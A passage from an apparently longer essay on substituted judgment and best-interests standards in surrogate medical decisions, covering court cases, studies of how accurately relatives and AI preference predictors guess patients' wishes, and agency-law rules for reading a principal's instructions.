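| Substituted judgment | Decides as the person would have decided, going by their known wishes, values and habits |
| Best interests | Decides by what is good for the person, with their wishes as one factor or none |
| Best interpretation of will and preferences | Works out what the person most probably wants from everything they have communicated, and follows that |

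### From a family allowance to a respirator

English judges first used substituted judgment to make gifts from the estates of people who had lost their sanity. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), a relative of one such man, Hinde, asked for an allowance from his estate, although Hinde had no legal duty to support this relative. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, held that the court could do what Hinde would probably have done if sane, and he reasoned that a man in Hinde's position would not want to see his relations begging. A judge who considered only Hinde's own comfort would have kept the money for him.

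American courts later applied the idea to medical treatment. On 15 April 1975, Karen Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of 15 minutes. The brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has cycles of sleep and waking but no awareness. Her doctors refused to disconnect her respirator, and her father asked for the authority to have it disconnected. *In Re Quinlan* (1976) required the New Jersey Supreme Court to decide whether anyone else could exercise her right to refuse treatment.

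Karen had reportedly told friends, when talking about people who were terminally ill, that she would not want doctors to prolong her life in that way. The court found these remarks too "remote and impersonal" to show what she would choose. It still allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" about whether she would refuse, provided that her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable chance of recovering awareness. It expected society to accept the family's answer because most people would choose the same for themselves. The court had therefore set aside the evidence about Karen and relied on her family's opinion and a belief about people in general. Nine years later, it admitted that it had been wrong to disregard what she said. (Karen went on breathing without the respirator and lived until 1985.)

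Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to express a view about medical treatment. He was 67, had a profound intellectual disability and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976, doctors found that he had acute leukaemia. Chemotherapy would make him very ill and offered a 30–40% chance of remission, which would probably last two to 13 months. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. Most patients who can choose accept chemotherapy.

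A judge ordered that doctors should not treat Saikewicz's leukaemia. In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered whether a court could refuse treatment for a person who could not decide for himself, and how it should make that decision. The court adopted substituted judgment, under which the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent but took his actual incapacity into account.

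This condition explains why the court did not simply follow what most patients choose. Other patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes the pain easier to bear. Saikewicz would have known only that people were hurting him and perhaps holding him down. The court suggested that a fair comparison would require asking how many people would accept a painful and unfamiliar procedure in strange surroundings if they could not understand its benefits. It upheld the decision not to treat him. He died of pneumonia, without pain, before the court published its reasons.

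### Conroy's three tests

Claire Conroy was 84 and lived in a nursing home. She had severe dementia and could not speak or swallow enough food to survive, so nurses fed her through a tube in her nose. Unlike Karen Quinlan, she was conscious. She sometimes moaned when staff moved her and smiled when someone combed her hair. Her nephew and guardian, Thomas Whittemore, wanted the tube removed. She died during the litigation, but the New Jersey Superior Court decided the case anyway, in *In re Conroy* (1983), because it thought the issues were important enough. The case then went to the state's highest court.

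The New Jersey Supreme Court's *In the Matter of Claire C. Conroy* (1985) addressed when a surrogate may refuse life-sustaining treatment for a patient who cannot decide and who is conscious but has severe, permanent impairments and probably less than a year to live. The court set out three tests, for cases with strong evidence of the patient's wishes, some evidence, and none.

1. Under the subjective test, it is clear that this patient would have refused the treatment in these circumstances. The surrogate may then refuse it without weighing the pleasures and pains of the patient's life.
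2. Under the limited-objective test, there is some trustworthy evidence that the patient would have refused, but not enough to be clear. The surrogate may refuse only if the pain and suffering of continued life markedly outweigh the pleasure and satisfaction the patient can still get from it.
3. Under the pure-objective test, there is no trustworthy evidence of the patient's wishes. The surrogate may refuse only if the burdens clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and the pain is so severe that prolonging life would be inhumane.

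If a patient meets none of these tests, treatment continues. Only the first is substituted judgment in the full sense. The third is a strict form of best interests, and the second combines the two. Calling the last two tests "objective" is more honest than the approach in *Quinlan*, where the court described the family's opinion as Karen's own choice after finding that it could not tell what she would have chosen. Conroy's case met none of the tests. The evidence of her wishes was good enough for the second but not the first, and the doctors could not establish how much pain she felt.

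Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (1987), explained what counts as strong evidence. Hilda Peter, a 65-year-old former hospital secretary, was in a persistent vegetative state. The court considered a living will the best evidence, but she had not made one. She had signed a document giving a close friend, Eberhard Johanning, authority over her medical care, and he reported that she had told him to refuse treatment in such a situation. Nine other reliable second-hand accounts supported his report. The court held that this evidence together was clear and convincing.

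The court also ruled that the second and third tests do not apply to vegetative patients, because they feel no pain or pleasure to weigh. If such a patient has left no clear evidence, the family may rely on its best judgment, as in *Quinlan*. This is a little odd, because a surrogate needs less proof about a patient who can no longer react to anything than about one who still smiles when someone combs her hair. The court justified the difference by reasoning that a vegetative patient would not lose any further experiences by dying.

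### How much proof Nancy Cruzan's parents needed

Missouri required stronger evidence than New Jersey. Nancy Cruzan's car overturned in January 1983, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, leaving her in a persistent vegetative state. With a feeding tube she might have lived another 30 years, but her parents wanted to stop the feeding. A former housemate recalled that Nancy had said, in a fairly serious conversation about a year before the accident, that she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". The trial judge thought this statement was enough. Missouri's highest court considered it unreliable and required either a formal living will or clear and convincing evidence of her wishes.

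In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the narrower question of whether the Constitution allows a state to demand that much proof, and held by five votes to four that it does. The majority reasoned that nobody can correct a mistaken decision to withdraw treatment, whereas a mistaken decision to continue leaves time for someone to discover new evidence of the patient's wishes or for doctors to find a better treatment. A state may therefore place more of the risk of error on those who want to stop treatment.

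Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that both mistakes are irrevocable from the patient's point of view, because nobody can give her back the years of a life she did not want. His objection is strong for someone with Nancy's reported views. The majority's argument works better when waiting does the person little harm and preserves a real chance of learning more.

The majority also held that Missouri did not have to accept the family's judgment. Nobody doubted that Nancy's parents loved her, but the majority reasoned that close relatives may find it unbearable to watch someone live in such a condition, and that there is "no automatic assurance" that they would choose as she would have. Researchers have since measured how often relatives correctly guess a patient's wishes. Her parents could probably have made the decision in New Jersey, where courts did not require clear and convincing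 evidence from the family of a vegetative patient.

A high standard of proof is particularly hard on people who have expressed their wishes only in conversation. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, cited a 1988 survey in which 56% of people had told relatives what they would want in an irreversible coma, but only 15% had filled out a living will. She suggested that states should also respect a person's advance choice of a surrogate. The majority answered this concern by pointing to the law of wills, under which a genuine wish sometimes fails because it is not in writing. In Nancy's case, more evidence emerged later. According to EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*, Missouri's courts eventually found that it justified her parents' request.

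### Wishes inside a best-interests test

In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for an adult without capacity to act in that person's best interests, and there is no separate test of substituted judgment. Under section 4, the decision-maker must not rely merely on the person's age, appearance or condition, and must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity and when. They must also help the person take part in the decision as far as possible. A decision about life-sustaining treatment must not come from a desire to bring about the person's death.

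The decision-maker must then consider three kinds of evidence about the person, so far as they can reasonably find it:

- past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything the person wrote while capable
- beliefs and values that would probably influence the person's decision if they had capacity
- other factors the person would probably consider if able to do so

They must also consult carers and others interested in the person's welfare where that is practical and appropriate. The section does not rank any of this evidence or fix its weight. However, doctors must follow an advance decision to refuse treatment if it is valid and covers the situation, even if they think treatment would be better for the patient.

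The UK Supreme Court explained the best-interests test in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James, a 68-year-old musician, went into hospital in May 2012 with a complication of earlier cancer treatment. He developed an infection and organ failure and came to depend on a ventilator. The hospital wanted permission to withhold three treatments, including resuscitation, if his condition got worse. His family thought he would want to keep fighting. The trial judge refused permission, partly because James still enjoyed seeing his family and friends. The Court of Appeal granted it after his health had declined further, and he died ten days later.

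Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, said the test is meant to consider things from this patient's point of view, although his wishes do not automatically prevail. She rejected the suggestion by some of the appeal judges that the patient's wishes meant what a reasonable patient would want. The court approved the trial judge's approach but accepted the Court of Appeal's result, because James had become much more ill by the time of the appeal.

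The English test has a practical advantage over substituted judgment because decision-makers can admit that nobody can tell what the person would have wanted and still have a legal basis for deciding. But the test also lets a court override a wish it understands, and it is hard to predict how much weight a given judge will give that wish.

The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults. In a 2014 statement on equal recognition before the law, it called on states to replace surrogates who impose their own view of a person's welfare with supporters who help the person decide. If substantial efforts still do not reveal what the person wants, the supporter should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The committee's statements carry authority but do not bind national courts. Britain has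 ratified the convention, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

This standard is close to substituted judgment, but it does not require anyone to imagine the person with abilities they lack. A supporter of Joseph Saikewicz would have started from what frightened or calmed him. However, a person's will and preferences can conflict. A man in a manic episode may want to give away savings that he spent years putting aside for his children. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has criticised the committee for not explaining which should prevail in such a case.

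### Is there any fact about what Saikewicz would have chosen?

It makes sense to ask what Karen Quinlan would have decided in a brief lucid moment, because she had been a capable adult with opinions and habits. A lucid Saikewicz would have had a different life, different memories and probably different values. Critics object that this hypothetical man would be so unlike the real Saikewicz that there is no fact about what Saikewicz himself would choose.

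New York's highest court took this view in *In re Storar* (1981), a case about a 52-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability and bladder cancer, whose mother wanted to stop his blood transfusions. The court thought it unrealistic to speculate about what he would want if competent, and likened this, as an expert had, to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" It refused to let the transfusions stop, noting that they did not cause excessive pain. *Is 'substituted judgment' a valid legal concept?* also objects that courts first give an incapable person all of a capable person's rights to decide, and then assume that he exercises them as a capable person would.

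One reply is that equal respect requires the doctrine. The Massachusetts court argued that if capable people may refuse chemotherapy, forcing it on everyone who lacks capacity would treat them as less worthy. The law professor Susan Martyn describes the dilemma behind this concern, in which letting a helpless person die early conflicts with the right to live, but continuing treatment may amount to near torture. Equal respect does rule out a policy of always forcing treatment on people who lack capacity. However, a surrogate can also refuse treatment because it would be bad for the patient, without claiming that the patient chose to refuse it.

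The court relied on real facts about Saikewicz, such as his inability to cooperate with treatment or understand why it hurt. Defenders of substituted judgment can also cite these facts, but the facts bear directly on his welfare. The guardian appointed to represent him had already recommended against treatment as "in his best interests", for largely the same reasons. Substituted judgment changed how the court described the decision but provided no evidence of a choice by Saikewicz.

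Some judges have accepted this and defended the fiction anyway. A California appeals court wrote in 1988 that a right to choose that survives incapacity is "a legal fiction at best", but that it leads to decisions closer to the patient's interests than keeping everyone alive by every available means. The fiction can also serve other people's interests. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), Kentucky's highest court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from a man who lacked capacity and give it to his brother. It found that both brothers would benefit and presumed that the donor would have agreed. The transplant may have been good for the donor, who depended on his brother emotionally, but he had made no decision for the court to carry out.

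The objection is weaker for people who once had capacity. A woman who has been a committed Jehovah's Witness for 30 years would almost certainly refuse a blood transfusion, even if she never discussed the particular operation. In other cases, a patient's values may rule out some options but leave more than one open. The philosopher Daniel Brudney argues that a surrogate can aim for an authentic decision, meaning one that fits who the person was, without having to work out what the person would have chosen. This is a reasonable aim, but two honest surrogates could reach different answers, and neither could prove that the patient would have agreed.

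### Margo's earlier and present wishes

In 1991, the medical student Andrew Firlik described Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order, painted the same picture every day and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still capable, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He then imagined that she caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

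Dworkin argued for following the earlier wishes:

1. People have experiential interests, in enjoying what they do, and critical interests, in living a life that is good by their own convictions.
2. Critical interests concern a life as a whole. The final years can therefore make someone's life better or worse by those convictions, even if the person no longer remembers or understands them.
3. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and values. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes have no claim to respect on grounds of autonomy.
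4. She could do it when she signed the document, and she has since lost the capacity to change her mind in the relevant sense.
5. Respect for her autonomy and concern for her critical interests therefore both favour withholding the antibiotics.

Dworkin had raised a similar question about dignity in an earlier essay, *Autonomy and the Demented Self*. If the way carers treat a man with dementia still affects the dignity of the capable person he used to be, they may owe him dignified treatment out of respect for his whole life. Dworkin accepted that people might have other good reasons, such as compassion, for giving Margo the antibiotics, but he insisted that doing so would violate her autonomy.

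Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995 that doctors should treat the woman in front of them:

1. Margo enjoys her life now, and the antibiotics would let her go on enjoying it.
2. Many people take life as it comes and do not much care whether it forms a coherent whole, so critical interests should not automatically outweigh present experience.
3. When Margo signed the document, she may have had a mistaken idea of what dementia would be like for her. She can no longer learn that she was wrong and revise her instructions.
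4. If dementia has destroyed enough of her memory and character, the woman who signed may not even be the same person in the sense that would give her authority over Margo now.
5. Margo's carers should therefore protect her present interests and treat the pneumonia.

Dresser's fourth premise is the most contested, but her argument doesn't need it. Even someone who is certain that Margo is the same person may think that her present enjoyment counts for more than a conviction she has lost. The real disagreement is about how much weight to give Dworkin's second premise. The law of wills offers him some support, since courts honour the wishes of people who will never know the result. But those people are dead and have no present pleasures to lose, whereas following Margo's earlier convictions would deprive her of days she enjoys.

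The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has questioned the third premise. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things long after they have lost the ability to plan. Valuing something, in her sense, means thinking it important as well as wanting it. If Margo is proud of her paintings, she may retain more autonomy than Dworkin allows. Under English law, a written refusal can bind her doctors, but it loses its force if she has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Mental Capacity Act leaves open whether the contented behaviour of someone who has lost capacity could count.

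### When an assistant cannot ask

Most principals are capable adults, and an agent normally has to follow their current instructions. The surrogate cases are therefore useful to an assistant mainly when its principal cannot answer. Suppose the traveller to Speedway is unconscious in hospital a week before the race, and the assistant has authority to manage his bookings. He has a ticket that someone should use or sell.

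The New Jersey cases suggest ranking the evidence. A message from him saying "if I can't go, give the ticket to my sister" comes close to an advance directive. A remark that she would love to see the race is weaker, and a history of generous presents to her is weaker still. What most people would do with a spare ticket is the weakest evidence, and as in *Saikewicz*, it is useful only if his situation resembles theirs. The weaker the evidence, the stronger the independent reasons for acting should be, and the more the assistant should prefer a step he could reverse if he recovers.

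If the traveller has left no indication of his wishes, selling the ticket may still be sensible because he could use the money. The assistant should then record that it found no evidence of his wishes and acted on a judgment about his interests, not that he "would have wanted" the sale. A language model's confident prediction about him could rest mostly on what other people want, as in Arbel and Hoffman's test with hidden contract clauses, and his family could not tell unless the assistant listed the evidence that came from him.

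## How accurately relatives and prediction models guess a patient's wishes

Substituted judgment requires surrogates to predict what the patient would choose, and researchers have measured how well they do this since at least the 1980s. Researchers ask people who still have capacity which treatments they would accept in hypothetical situations. A relative separately predicts each answer, and the relative's accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match. Researchers use hypothetical situations because in most real decisions the patient cannot say what he or she would have wanted, so they cannot check the prediction.

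### Relatives are right about two times in three

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than those who had not.

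*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, quotes a typical question. It asks people to imagine that a stroke has left them in a coma and on a breathing machine, and that after a few months the doctor thinks they are unlikely to wake. It then asks whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

Accuracy varied with the scenario. In a subset of scenarios that Shalowitz and colleagues selected for a later comparison, surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that these scenarios were easier, because many involved the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Surrogates may do worse when the decision is real, because they are frightened and have to absorb complicated medical facts. Several studies found doctors even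 less accurate than relatives.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard et al., 2022) gives a range for surrogates' accuracy that starts at 54%, above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Some writers nevertheless describe surrogates as no better than chance, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* does. But a coin toss is too easy a test. If 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show how much relatives know about the individual.

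Later research gives little more reason to think that discussion improves accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that people who have discussed the subject are less likely to answer "don't know", but not clearly more likely to be right. In a diverse group of couples, people who had done advance care planning were no better at reporting their partners' preferences. This may be because families talk in general terms. "I wouldn't want to be a vegetable" doesn't settle whether someone would accept two weeks on a ventilator for a one-in-five chance of recovery.

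### Why relatives get it wrong

Surrogates tend to assume that patients want what the surrogates would want for themselves, which psychologists call projection. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. The participants' predictions were similar to the decisions they had made for themselves.

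Projection can work. Couples often share a religion or an attitude to risk, so a wife with no other evidence may guess reasonably well from her own wishes. It fails when the patient's wishes differ from hers, and the patient most needs her to notice those differences.

A surrogate may also know what the patient wants but still find it hard to act on that. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment, in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and judged what the surrogate should do. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more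 likely to recommend it.

Respondents' assumptions about dementia also mattered. They endorsed treatment 39.8% of the time for a patient with normal cognition and 21.5% of the time for one with dementia. Even when the patient had an advance directive requesting treatment, they were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. The vignettes left out the patient's chance of survival and earlier quality of life, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about both.

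Surrogates can also be wrong about the facts. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* reports that they often interpret a doctor's prognosis too optimistically and may remember the patient as more independent than he or she was. A surrogate who knows exactly what the patient values can still choose wrongly if they misunderstand the prognosis.

### Patients change their answers too

Some of the disagreement arises because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, who found that most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable over time but about 30% changed theirs. If 30% of people had reversed their answer to a yes-or-no question by the time they fell ill, a daughter who had memorised her father's original answer would have only a 70% chance of being right about his latest one.

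People can also answer inconsistently without changing their minds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time because he misreads the question or is in a low mood. If he answers twice, his answers will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

He therefore agrees with himself 82% of the time. A surrogate who knew his settled preference perfectly would match any one answer 90% of the time and would appear wrong the other 10%. We can't expect any surrogate to score 100%, and a score should be compared with how consistent the patients were.

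A patient's answer may also rest on a mistake. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, a Swiss survey of older adults, 65.2% wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Only 9.3% correctly estimated how many 70-year-olds given CPR outside a hospital survive to be discharged, and people who overestimated survival were more likely to want CPR. A wife who predicts that her husband would refuse CPR if he knew the odds may understand him well and still be counted wrong in a study that compares her prediction with his answer.

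### Predicting from people like the patient

A patient preference predictor uses the choices of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple version that uses no information about who the patient is. They derived its rule from existing opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't want it.

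The rule, which treats all patients alike, was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time on the same scenarios. The comparison somewhat favoured the rule, because the researchers left out scenarios that the surveys did not cover. Many scenarios also gave no percentages, so the researchers had to treat a phrase such as "unlikely to recover" as a prediction of refusal.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. The researchers would then fit a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter their details and condition, and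 the model would estimate how likely they were to want a given treatment.

A prediction model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about the same people every time. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A model that always predicted the majority's preference would be right about that 75% and wrong about everyone else. More detailed data would help only if the minority differed from the majority in some way the survey recorded.

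### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that would learn from the individual. They call it the P4. Developers would take a general language model and train it further on text by or about one person, a process called fine-tuning. The text could include:

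- emails, blog posts and social media posts, along with records of past treatment decisions
- the person's own answers, given while capable, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices in experiments that make the person trade one consideration against another
- what relatives and friends believe the person would want

Developers could give medically relevant text more weight by repeating it more often during training. They could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which would combine the two kinds of predictor.

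Doctors or relatives would then describe the patient's condition and ask the model what the patient would probably want. Earp and colleagues hope it could also predict how much the patient would want the family involved, and how strong and certain each preference is. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A P4 might predict from her own writing that she would accept it, even if a population model predicted that most women like her would refuse.

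Earp and colleagues had not completed a prototype when they returned to the subject in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The closest test of the idea used other machine-learning methods. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each person would want CPR. The first model used demographic facts, the second added information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal values and attitudes.

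All three models predicted better than the participants' partners. The best model's accuracy was 70.6% and the partners' was about 58%, according to the podcast Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*. Many partners answered that they didn't know, which may partly explain their low score. If these participants resembled those in the other Swiss survey, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have beaten that guess by only about five percentage points. Demographic facts such as age and sex contributed more to its predictions than personal values did.

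### Can a language model learn one patient's preferences?

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between cancer treatments that differed in cost, side effects and chances of survival. Given 28 choices by each of 50 patients, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The patients were synthetic. The researchers had generated their choices from real patients' answers and later described the data as homogeneous, so the test shows mainly that GPT-4 could learn a typical patient's preferences.

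Their follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), gave 605 synthetic kidney patients differing preferences. GPT-4 predicted which of two kidneys a patient would accept with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. It reached most of that accuracy after one choice, which suggests that much of it came from preferences nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. The gain of 4.5 percentage points better indicates what the model learned about each individual, and it is small enough to be partly chance.

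Examples helped even less in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tested whether language models could predict a person's moral judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. Giving the models 20 of that person's earlier decisions produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose and 76% when they could remain undecided. The examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well.

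Other researchers have built "digital twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would. A team from Stanford and Google DeepMind gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, had the models answer a social survey, and compared their answers with the people's own. Earp and colleagues report a score of about 85%, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives 86% for twins built from both interviews and surveys.

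*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's consistency when answering the same questions two weeks later. A score of 85% means that the twin matched the person's answers 85% as often as the person's own repeated answers did. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be "much better than most human surrogates", but the surrogates' 68% is a raw score, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If patients repeated 80% of their own answers, the surrogates' adjusted score would also be 85% (0.68 ÷ 0.80).

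*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) tested "digital twins", models that predict how a particular person would answer, using more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. The twins were right 71.7% of the time on average, while people matched their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an adjusted score of about 88%. More than a dozen variations in the method, including some fine-tuning, gave broadly similar results. The questions were not about medical treatment, so the study does not show that twins would predict a patient's wishes better than relatives do.

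A twin can also have high average accuracy without capturing the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compared models' predictions of people's personality scores with what the models would predict for people in general. Many configurations stayed close to the general prediction and still had low average error, because most people are fairly near the average. GPT-4 did best at picking up individual differences, but only for some traits. Accuracy about groups is a separate matter, and twins can fall short there too. Those in *Twin-2K-500* reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked, which are patterns across many people's answers.

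Better tests would report accuracy separately for patients who depart from the majority, as Arbel and Hoffman did for unusual contract clauses.

### Is a correct prediction enough?

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were very accurate. Starke and Jox, who both later worked on the Swiss prediction models, argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that respecting patients' autonomy requires engaging with the reasons behind their preferences, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody holds relatives to this standard. If a son correctly reports that his father would refuse a ventilator but can't explain why, doctors don't ignore him.

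The reply defeats a requirement to understand the patient's reasons, but the comparison between relatives and models is imperfect. A son who repeats what his father told him is passing on a decision his father made, while a model that predicts refusal from the father's age and politics is not, even if the prediction is right. The difference is smaller if the model can cite evidence. Earp and colleagues imagine one citing an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. The family can read the email and judge it for themselves, even if the model based its prediction on something else.

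*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised predictor adds little. If the patient left relevant evidence, the family can use it directly, and if the patient left none, the model has nothing personal to learn from. But a family may not have time to search 30 years of emails, or may not know that an important one exists. A search tool could find that email without predicting what the patient would want.

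Personal data can also mislead. People are selective about how they present themselves on social media, and medical records may not contain what patients said. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the care orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on such records could learn what doctors ordered and present it as what the patient wanted.

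A P4 may also fall back on what most people would choose if it has too little personal evidence, or if its training gives that evidence too little weight. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that developers can fix by adjusting the training. They may be right, but results for individual differences were weak in other tests, so someone would have to show that the fix works for medical choices. Until then, an unusual patient could be worse off with a P4 than with a predictor that openly relies on demographics, because the family would believe the P4's prediction was personal.

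Families might also defer too much to the predictor. Critics worry that a single confident answer would be hard to resist during a crisis, and that a wife who disagreed with it would feel she had to prove her case. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional, families to receive counselling, and people to be responsible for the final decision. They add that disagreeing with the prediction could prompt relatives to notice that their own grief or finances are influencing them.

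A model's stated confidence would help only if it were higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. In the kidney study, GPT-4's average confidence of about 79 out of 100 was close to its actual accuracy, but a family can't use an average to judge whether the model is wrong about their relative.

Researchers also have to decide whether a predictor should aim for the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values, a question raised by the philosopher Ben Schwan. Earp and colleagues favour the patient's values. For example, they would not want a predictor to reject intravenous medicine because the patient had a morbid fear of needles. But the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so they would count a prediction based on the patient's deeper values as an error when it differed from the stated choice.

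### Accuracy or a trusted person?

Patients may care who decides as well as what the decision is. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what a patient wants. This suggests that many people choose a relative partly because they expect the relative to know their wishes. However, the question drew attention to relatives' mistakes, and people told about algorithms' mistakes might have answered differently.

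Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates, and 21 supported using preference predictors. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. The surrogates thought they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictions might be biased against minorities.

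Using the predictor while the patient can still correct it could avoid part of this conflict. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to edit and approve. Someone with unusual wishes could then strike out a conventional answer, and whatever remained would be their own decision. Some people would probably approve the draft without reading it closely, so a doctor would still need to go through the important choices with them.

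## How an agent must read a principal's instructions

Agency law covers people who delegate a task but can still answer questions, give new instructions and change their minds. A homeowner who hires an agent to sell a house, for example, may call later to take it off the market. Relatives and prediction models, by contrast, have to guess what a patient would want because the patient can no longer answer. Agency law is the closest legal parallel to an assistant's ordinary work because the assistant can usually message its principal.

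The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) set out the main American rules. Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent accepts. These rules can serve as a model for how an AI assistant should read instructions, though they do not bind it.

### Reasonable belief at the moment of acting

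An agent may do only what he has actual authority to do. Under section 2.01, he has that authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes, based on the principal's manifestations to him, that the principal wants him to act that way. An honest but careless misreading is not enough, and neither is the agent's own view of what would be good for the principal.

Under section 2.02, the agent's authority covers acts that the principal named or implied, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. An agent asked to sell a car may therefore advertise it without specific permission. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs, however odd it is. Otherwise the agent must read the word as a reasonable person in the same position would, considering the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty.

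This standard differs from the one in Lucy v. Zehmer, which let Lucy hold Zehmer to his outward words and buy his farm. An agent who knows what his principal means cannot hold him to his outward words. If a secretary has learned that her employer says "best hotel" when he means the cheapest one, she has to book the cheapest one.

The rule also protects an agent who had no way of knowing what the principal meant. In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and added that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents could find only about 400 tons within his price limit and shipped that. The merchant refused it. The House of Lords ruled for the agents because the order was open to more than one reading and they had honestly acted on one of them.

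Under section 8.09, an agent has a duty to act only within his actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions. If he exceeds his authority and the principal loses money, he may have to make up the loss.

### The owner of a menagerie

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the agency Restatement, explored these rules in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). In one of her examples, a menagerie's owner tells her agent, "Buy no more horses," and then a horse dies.

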